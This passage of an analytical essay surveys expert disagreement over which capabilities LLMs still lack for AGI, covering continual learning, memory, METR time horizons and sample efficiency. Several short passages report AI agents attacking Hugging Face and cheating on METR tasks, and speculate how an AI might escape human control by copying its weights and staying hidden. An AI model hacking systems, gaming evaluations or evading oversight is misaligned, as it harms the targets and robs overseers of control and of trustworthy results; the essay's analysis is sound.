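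Ilya Sutskever is looking for what the Israeli newspaper Calcalist describes as a fundamental principle of machine learning, and he doesn't expect more computing power to provide it. In his account, 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably get better models by spending more money. But the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for little learning. He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. His view carries some weight because he was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3.

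But most of his evidence is anecdotal and more than a year old. Developers may well have used ordinary engineering to make models circle between two bugs less often. It is harder to explain away why models need more data than people do.

Sutskever's company may soon test his idea. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that an investor expects the company's first model within days. It also reports unconfirmed claims, from unnamed experts and a social media post, that the model updates its weights while it reads, which would be a form of continual learning.

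Yann LeCun wants to replace LLMs rather than add to them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, and was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI Labs. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said in a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026 that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to anticipate what will happen, instead of predicting the next word.

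LeCun also argues that LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence is shown by solving a new problem without having trained for it. The Decoder quotes him paraphrasing the psychologist Jean Piaget on this point. The standard is reasonable, but LLMs do not obviously fail it. Hassabis, who is critical of their creativity, acknowledges that AI systems have been solving Erdős problems, open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had found. LeCun could reply that mathematics offers unusually clear feedback and that a model that can do it may still know very little about physical objects, but that is a narrower claim than saying LLMs are not intelligent.

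François Chollet starts from a similar idea of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so a program that has practised a task millions of times gets little credit for doing it well. Chollet also designed the abstract-reasoning test on which OpenAI's o3 surprised Bengio. In June 2024 he told Patel that LLMs were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He expected progress to come from combining neural networks with a search over possible programs, so that a system could work out a new procedure for each new problem. Six months later he described o3's result as a genuine advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks, but said o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy ones. He had revised his view of what LLM-based systems could do without changing his view of what was missing, which is consistent if o3 was already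 doing something like the search he had in mind.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, proposed four steps in *The Next Decade in AI: Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which he wrote a few months before GPT-3 came out. He called for systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI, start with extensive built-in knowledge, reason over that knowledge, and keep a running model of their situation. Since then, developers have greatly improved the reasoning of LLMs without following his proposal closely, although agents that write and run code do combine a neural network with symbolic software. Marcus regards these agents as support for his view, but whether they are depends on how much of the improvement comes from the symbolic software.

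Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, told New Scientist in March 2025 that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed to him misplaced, because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He also thought the benefits of conventional scaling had already levelled off. Developers have since made large gains, mostly from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer on each problem, so his claim about levelling off holds up better for pretraining than for scaling as a whole.

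### People who give no number

The heads of the two leading LLM companies are the least inclined to list missing ideas. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has long argued that computing power, data and a few simple training methods account for most progress. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, he expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything by 2027 or 2028, but he didn't list what was still missing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes a more recent claim from a revised version of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In it, the company says it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If so, it expects AI to help with any remaining steps.

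Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave at least three answers in 2025. In January he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". In August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, he said that the model did not learn continuously after deployment, and that this ability seemed to him like something AGI should have. Late in the year he told Kantrowitz that the term AGI was poorly defined, and that he wished everyone could agree that the field had "sort of whooshed by" it and was moving towards superintelligence. Continual learning was still missing, but his count of missing steps had fallen from one to none because the endpoint had changed. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he agreed with Altman, and Hassabis replied "absolutely not".

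Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have changed their minds about how near dangerous AI is, but neither has said how many steps remain. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. One reason was that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging weights, whereas people can pass on what they know only slowly, through language. He had come to suspect that this made digital systems better learners. If he is right, a model does not need a learning method as good as the brain's, and some of the gaps other people list matter less.

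Bengio's clearest statement about what is missing is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty others, including Bengio and Marcus. It defines AGI as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult, and divides those abilities into ten areas borrowed from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's worst gap was in storing long-term memories, where it scored close to zero. Bengio and Marcus disagree about a good deal, so it is useful that both co-authored this list. The percentages do not measure how much research remains, because one new idea might fill several of the gaps, and the last few points in a single area might take years.

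Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody can count the remaining steps. If Anyone Builds It says that more insights may be needed, like those behind AlexNet or the game-playing program AlphaZero, or that models may quietly cross some threshold without any. In July 2025, LLMs still struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning, for instance when playing the video game Pokémon. Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to work on those weaknesses and then on whatever came next. They note that AI had trouble talking coherently in 2019, but that this didn't mean success was twenty years away. They add that private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012.

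The argument is a persuasive reason not to infer a long delay from a present failure, but it is weaker evidence that the delay will be short, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe obstacles that researchers overcame. Such a list would leave out an obstacle that has remained unsolved for fifty years.

### Why the counts do not line up

These commentators' counts range from zero to four, but taking the middle value would be misleading because the counts don't measure the same thing. Their different endpoints are only part of the problem. Marcus was counting steps to a system as dependable as an ordinary adult, Hassabis to one that could match Einstein, and Yudkowsky and Soares to one that would far surpass him. Marcus's count is the highest of the three even though his endpoint is the least advanced.

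They also divide the work differently. Sutskever's single gap covers most of what other people list separately. A model that generalised as people do would need far fewer examples, so it could learn a job while doing it, which is most of what Hassabis and Karpathy mean by continual learning. It would also carry skills over from tests to real work, which would remove much of the inconsistency. Sutskever's one breakthrough could therefore provide everything on Karpathy's list. LeCun's single replacement can also be divided into parts. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system with six modules, including the world model, a perception module, a short-term memory and a module that scores possible outcomes.

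Commentators also differ on what counts as a breakthrough. Sutskever discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether things are going well. In chess, for example, a player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong long before the game ends. Current models mostly learn from a score at the end, so an early signal would save a lot of wasted effort. Someone else might have called this the missing breakthrough, but Sutskever did not, because he thinks developers can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. *If Anyone Builds It*, by contrast, counts whatever made ChatGPT able to talk as one of the field's past insights, although that was mostly engineering. By that generous standard, the field has a breakthrough every year or two, so being two breakthroughs away would mean being only a few years away.

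A list of missing abilities also doesn't show which ones depend on others. If solving continual learning would automatically lead to long-term planning, a list containing both requires only one discovery. If the two are independent, different teams can work on them at the same time, and the harder one determines how long it takes to get both. None of the commentators says which case he has in mind, though this affects the expected delay more than whether the list has two items or four.

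### The count and the level of concern

Someone can think many steps are missing and still worry about the danger, as Russell does. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* listed several conceptual breakthroughs that he thought AI still needed, but its main purpose was to warn that people could lose control of AI. He reasoned that nobody can tell when a breakthrough will come, and that making the resulting system safe might take just as long as building it.

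The same pattern appears among people who forecast dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November conversation between Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think that society needs a plan either way. A 20% chance of something so disruptive justifies worry, even for someone who thinks it will probably take much longer.

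Commentators who think few steps remain are not always worried. LeCun thinks one design is missing, and he is building it. In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Part of his reason is that he thinks LLMs are too limited to do it. That alone would be no reason to think his own design is safe, but he also sees safety as a matter of competent engineering. He told Forlini that recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, were "totally preventable" and that the supposedly sealed test environments were leaky and badly designed.

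He may be right about the test environments. But the attack shows that LLMs, which he considers a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, can already break into a company, so their limits are not reassuring enough to support his argument.

Hassabis's views fall between LeCun's and Russell's. In July he called for urgent action in the "precious window" before AGI, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. The Free Press Journal relays a report that he warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. He also argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and he told the Wall Street Journal that the future is neither all disaster nor all nirvana.

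Yudkowsky and Soares are no surer than Hassabis about what is still missing, but they are far more alarmed. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers say that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. They would be uncomfortable ruling out its arrival within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Hassabis mostly on whether anyone could control such a system.

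Seven of the people in the table (Hassabis, Sutskever, Russell, Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Altman) signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it. The seven signers disagree about whether scaling will supply most of what is still missing.

### What each of them has to gain

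Nearly everyone in the table has a financial or reputational stake in his answer. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, and investors would pay less for an LLM company if they thought LLMs were a dead end. Altman has the same incentive, as does Karpathy since he joined Anthropic. Sutskever has raised $7 billion for a company with just over fifty employees, according to Globes. A company that small has better prospects if progress depends more on research than on scaling. LeCun and Chollet run start-ups based on the alternatives they recommend.

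Hassabis objected to Altman's remark, saying that AGI should not become a marketing term for commercial gain. His own answer suits Google's commercial interests. If AGI needs both scale and one or two new ideas, a company with large computers and a large research staff has the advantage. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's "deep and rich research bench" let it pursue both scale and new ideas.

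The critics and the people who worry about AI have interests too. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the failings of current AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and MIRI depends on donors who share its fears. LeCun attributes much of the alarm to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. In Paris he said such warnings were partly a way for people to present themselves as ethical. He also told Forlini that talk of extinction was the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to sell their products.

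In most of these cases, it is unclear whether people's interests shaped their views or the other way round. LeCun criticised LLMs while he worked at Meta, which was building them, and people often found companies because of what they already believe. The fairest way to use this information is to give less weight to how confident a person sounds and more to statements the speaker had something to lose by making. Hinton gave up a job to speak freely. Karpathy reversed his opinion in public, months before he had a job at Anthropic to protect. Anthropic's filing is a mixed case, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors but also has an incentive to disclose every risk its lawyers can think of.

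### Whether they speak for the field

These fourteen people are all men, and most of them have founded or run an AI company. They are also closely connected. Sutskever was Hinton's student, and LeCun spent a year in Hinton's laboratory. Vinyals worked under Hassabis, and Amodei, Altman, Karpathy and Sutskever were all at OpenAI. Journalists seek them out partly because they hold strong opinions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among fourteen people who didn't know each other.

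The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a broader but also imperfect sample of opinion with its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* in March 2025. Of the 475 people surveyed, about two-thirds were academics. The report found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

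The survey question was about scaling up current approaches, so the 76% figure doesn't show that most experts consider LLMs a dead end, although commentators often cite it as proof of that. Hassabis is certain that large models will be a key component, but he leans towards thinking that scaling is not enough, so he might well have answered "unlikely". LeCun could have given the same answer for very different reasons. The 76% therefore includes people who think one addition is missing as well as people who would start again. The respondents also chose to take part, academics have less access to the newest models than company researchers do, and everyone answered before the advances of the past year and a half. The survey is decent evidence that in early 2025 most researchers outside the leading companies expected to need at least one new idea, but it doesn't show how many.

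Carla Zoe Cremer had looked for the reasons behind such answers several years earlier. For *Deep Limitations? Examining Expert Disagreement over Deep Learning* (2021), she interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could lead to human-level AI. They named 40 limitations between them. Lined up as a count, that would be a very long road. Cremer did not treat it as one. She looked for the open scientific questions underneath, and traced the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to five:

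- whether networks can form abstract concepts
- whether they can generalise far enough beyond their training data
- whether they can build models that explain what they observe
- whether planning will emerge without anyone designing it in
- whether a system must act on the world to learn about causes, or can learn enough by watching

Cremer's interviews predate ChatGPT, and the evidence on planning has shifted most since then. Agents built on LLMs now carry out attacks with dozens of steps, although they learned to do so through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Two of the other questions are still disputed under different names. Sutskever's objection is about generalisation, and LeCun's is about explanatory models. The experts Cremer interviewed often agreed on what networks could not yet do, but disagreed about whether extending the same methods would fix this, as Hassabis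 and LeCun still do.

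## The missing capabilities most often named, one by one

The five capabilities most often listed as missing are continual learning, long-term memory, reliability over long tasks, sample efficiency and world models. Researchers worked on all five in 2025 and 2026, with very uneven results. Some matter a good deal for AGI, but a dangerous agent would hardly need them.

### Continual learning and forgetting

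An accountant who spends a year at a firm gets better at the job in ways she couldn't fully write down, but a deployed LLM's weights don't change. Continuing to train the model on each day's work causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers have known about this problem since the late 1980s.

A network with only two weights can show how training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. The network multiplies its first input by one weight and its second input by the other, then adds the results. Its old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which it does with both weights set to 1. Its new task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. It currently outputs 1, so training raises the first weight until it reaches 3. The second weight has no effect on this output, so training doesn't change it. The network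 now does the new task perfectly but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training didn't reach them because it was reducing only the error on the new task.

An LLM has billions of weights, and most of them contribute to many skills at once, so a month of training on one company's accounts could make it worse at French. The most direct remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which in the small network would lead to 3 and −1. This takes a lot of computation when there are trillions of tokens of old examples. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that old skills depend on, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Both methods protect old skills but leave less room for learning anything new.

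Most developers therefore change what the model reads rather than its weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Notes and longer context windows let a model look up what happened last time, but they don't make it more skilled.

Regular retraining does change the weights. nathom's *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a company that collects its coding agent's successful work and trains a new model on it every month. nathom accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but denies that it is continual learning. The lessons arrive late and are the same for every customer. A firm that keeps its accounts private would get no benefit from what the model had learned at that firm.

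### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, doesn't think these substitutes amount to continual learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) takes its idea of continual learning from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and the deep Q network, an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games. Each program permanently changes its weights after experience, so it can start with random moves and become an expert without seeing anyone play well. Byrnes thinks people learn in a broadly similar way. Humanity invented language, mathematics and science, he writes, "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". He also thinks no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

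Byrnes argues that LLMs, which learn largely by imitating text, can't pick up the writers' capacity for continual learning. He imagines a transformer that watches a deep Q network learn the game Breakout over a million rounds and learns to predict its next move. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes expects it to copy the standard of play it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the network would. The network improves by repeatedly changing its weights, with each change building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes while reading its context. A learner with unlimited computing power could discover the network's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can represent only what fits into a pass through its layers.

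A second thought experiment explains why he thinks the number of layers matters. Developers remove all linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. It has to make sense of the books from the beginning each time it produces a token. A student does not have to start over, because understanding the earlier chapters has already changed her brain.

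One commenter on the post replied that once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write itself an explanation, and its early layers can start from that explanation next time. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that turn out to help. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought more scale might be enough. Byrnes answered that the explanation is only another page of textbook, which the unchanged network has to interpret from scratch for every token.

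Other readers thought Byrnes was wrong to blame imitation. One pointed out that a transformer can carry out only about as many learning updates in a single pass as it has layers, however developers have trained it. The architecture would then be at fault, and a network that carried a large memory forward from token to token might avoid the problem. Byrnes accepted that such a network could exist in principle, but doubted that training would ever find it.

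The experimental evidence is thin on both sides, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One reader cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to outdo the program it had learned from, then conceded that he had misread the graph. Byrnes proposed a clean test in which the training data stops before the teacher has finished improving, to see whether the imitator continues to improve without it. He doesn't think any published work has passed this test. Another reader reported that a small network had learned to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and continued to learn until step 100. That is the right kind of success, but on a very simple problem and with a different type of network.

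### Learning in the weights

Several groups have tried to update a model's weights quickly without a full training run. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a helper network to read a document and immediately produce a few extra weights for the main model. The helper is trained to approximate the result of thousands of ordinary training steps. In SEAL, a method from MIT, a model selects the material for its own updates. One commenter took this work as evidence that LLMs are not at an inherent disadvantage. Byrnes called it cool but said it wasn't what he meant, since he is asking for a system that builds new concepts on top of other new concepts for years.

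*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, reports that no frontier model can learn by updating its weights after deployment. Safe Superintelligence's first model would be an exception if the unconfirmed claims about it are true. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the gap a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect anyone to solve it within a few years. Two months later, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, there is no public sign of one.

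Whether this gap needs a breakthrough depends on how much a model has to learn. Learning one firm's accounting habits looks like an engineering problem that better notes and occasional retraining may well solve. Founding a new branch of mathematics and building on it for decades is harder, and Byrnes has given a good reason to doubt that longer context will be enough. He does expect somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, and he says his argument doesn't rule out LLMs reaching superintelligence.

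A model can help a terrorist without continual learning, and an agent can break into a company over a few days without it. A system trying to stay out of human control for years would have to adapt as people changed their defences, though it might retrain itself in the ordinary way if it had a copy of its own weights. The case for needing continual learning is strongest for superintelligence. But the commenter who defended written explanations argued that AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and optimisation, so a system might automate much of that research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes did not really answer this point.

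### Long-term memory

Memory is a narrower problem than continual learning. A person who learns that a client dislikes phone calls remembers it at the right moment without checking notes. An LLM's memory files are enough for a preference like this, but it is less clear that they are enough for a year of complicated work.

Keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of memory. For each token in view, a transformer stores some numbers in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A fairly typical model might have 70 billion weights and 80 layers, and store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.33 megabytes per token, so a million tokens take up roughly 330 gigabytes, compared with only 140 gigabytes for the weights. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, base their case for moving knowledge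 into the weights on this growth in memory use. Their arithmetic is right, though they are not neutral, because their employer, Baseten, sells services for running AI models.

When the context window fills up, software can ask the model to summarise its work, a technique called compaction. The model then continues from the summary and loses anything the summary leaves out, unless it was saved to a file. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats stored memories as much the same thing as these summaries, and predicts that the combination will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using notes and finding information in long contexts.

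A model must also pick out which memories are relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test with an irrelevant note about apples at the start of the context. Claude ignored the note, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a related problem. He wrote that Claude had seemed to learn book-length texts about as well as a person when it read them from start to finish, but once it began looking up passages as needed, it resembled someone who owns the book and hasn't read it. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that choosing which information to read is harder than storing it.

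Most of this looks like engineering, and models are already improving at it without a new design. A harder problem is that some memories are useful only to someone who understands them. Byrnes imagines giving an adult from 30,000 BC a database with the contents of 1,000 modern textbooks and asking him to design a laser scanner. The database would contain every fact he needed, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. A database does help people who already have the background, and LLMs have more background than any person.

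The dangerous agents described earlier have managed with crude memory. Those that attacked Hugging Face used shared messages and files, which also recorded what they had tried. Long-term memory matters more for a system that has to follow a plan for months, especially if people are deleting its files.

### How METR measures long tasks

Much of what people call planning may be the ability to recover from errors. A person who spends a month on a project usually notices when something has gone wrong and fixes it. Agents have been worse at this, and their small mistakes add up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting twenty steps right in a row is 36% (0.95^20). If it fixed half of its mistakes, the chance would rise to about 60%.

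The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The curve is logistic, which means S-shaped, and it uses the logarithm of the time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. One way to write it is

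*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*k* equals one quarter. If *k* is small, success falls away slowly, and the 80% horizon is many times shorter than the 50% one.

The table gives the horizons of some leading models. The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and the higher value for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most of the others come from METR's data file as Metavert copied it in October, after METR had corrected an error in its fitting.

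| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | Not in the file copied |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | Not in the file copied |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes; about 4.9 hours after the correction | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | About 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
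| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | At least 16 hours; 17.4 in the data file | 3.1 hours |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8, and the curve then gives a success rate of about 91% on tasks that take a person one hour. At that rate, about one job in eleven would need redoing, so an employer would still want to check the work.

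The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run, so the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra spent on the Zero Energy network is not a horizon. METR compares models with people who are new to a project, like a freelancer on the first day, because someone who knows the project would be faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

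### Where the horizon stops being reliable

METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until November. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert, and the plausible range for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The results also depend on how cheating is counted. In June, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

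METR had to build harder tests. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to assess (METR, 2026). The full update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

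That is roughly a tenfold increase a year. In response to the January figures, a forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. If the 3.6-month figure is right, the slowdown hasn't started.

The same update found a large weakness in models' judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best current explanation for why progress has been so much faster on long tasks that a program can check than on those that require judgment is that reinforcement learning needs a score.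 A program can check code in seconds, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Work inside companies falls between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) is around two or three hours, well below a working week.

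In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate what AI can do by a large and growing margin. He is right, and METR agrees, that nobody should read the chart as a measure of ordinary work. But success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is fast, though slower than METR's trend. The real-world figures justify later dates than the chart does, but they are not evidence that progress has stalled.

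Reliability on tasks with a clear goal has improved with scale and engineering, and nothing suggests that a new idea is needed. Tasks that depend on judgment might require a new way to train models when their work can't be scored quickly. A cyberattack has a clear goal, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so an agent could do serious damage with only the kind of reliability that is improving quickly. A permanent escape would also involve choices with no quick feedback, such as whom to trust and when to stay hidden, so models' weak judgment offers some protection against it for now.

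### Sample efficiency and generalization

A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Developers train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The gap is also large in games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human play and then 13,300 years of play against itself, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year. Sutskever treats learning from few examples and generalizing well as one problem, because a few examples leave most situations uncovered and a person who learns from them must be generalizing well.

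*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that most of this difference comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent about seventeen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies by sight. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but with the main visual cues hidden they took more than twenty minutes and moved almost at random. Most of the changes had little effect on a reinforcement learning program, because it had started with no knowledge of what the objects were.

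The post also estimates that a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about fifteen times as much information as a leading text collection contains. Companies have also had little reason to make models learn from less text while text was plentiful. When researchers do try, they often succeed. Training on the same text four times works nearly as well as having four times as much text. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on artificial moving patterns before giving it any language, and it then learned from ordinary text about one and a half times as fast.

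Brain size is another part of the explanation, and here the post's case is weaker. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps fifteen times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, and larger networks need less data. How much less follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the model's error, *N* its number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. In the most efficient design, the second and third terms are about the same size. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could nearly double without increasing the error. With the published value of *β*, about 0.28, the model could then train on about a ninth of the data. A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* makes the same objection, estimating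 about a tenfold reduction in data against a gap of a thousandfold to a millionfold. The formula may not apply to brains, but the post relies on it.

Byrnes raised two further objections in the comments. People born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, even though, by his estimate, more than 99% of the information that reaches the brain from the senses is visual. He argued that visual data therefore doesn't explain why children learn so quickly from so few words. He also denied that his argument depended on an unfair comparison. No existing algorithm, he said, could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data.

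The post conceded that a few algorithmic ideas were still missing, but predicted that they would resemble current methods. It gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far more driving than thirty hours, but far less than billions of miles.

Another answer comes from O'Neill, who accepts in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* that pretraining is extremely wasteful but argues that the gap measures the wrong stage of learning. A finished model often picks up an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did. However, its score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% without software designed by OpenAI, according to Live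 Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This kind of learning is quick as long as the new material resembles something in training. Byrnes's linear algebra example concerns material that doesn't.

So the gap is partly an artefact, partly a matter of scale, and probably partly due to a missing idea. The raw ratio of words to tokens overstates how much the missing idea matters, and the June post understates it. The gap makes little difference to most of the dangerous endpoints, because developers pay for the inefficient training once and can then run as many copies as they like. According to the post, a model could take over many jobs even if it always needed a hundred times as much data as a person. Poor sample efficiency would hold a system back mainly where data are scarce, as in a new kind of war or a science that depends on slow experiments, and a superintelligence would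 have to do well there too.

### World models of the physical world

People can predict what an action will do before they try it. Even a toddler expects a cup to fall when it's pushed off a table, and adults use such predictions to pour water or decide whether a shelf will hold. LLMs have learned a good deal about the world from written descriptions, but people leave out much that doesn't seem worth writing down. Developers also can't easily separate this knowledge from the rest of the model and use it to test actions in advance.

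Predicting video is an obvious alternative to predicting text, but a video contains far more detail than a model can predict. A camera on a windy street records the movement of every leaf. A model that must reproduce each pixel uses most of its capacity on the leaves and little on the car that is about to turn. LeCun designed his joint-embedding architecture, JEPA, to avoid this problem.

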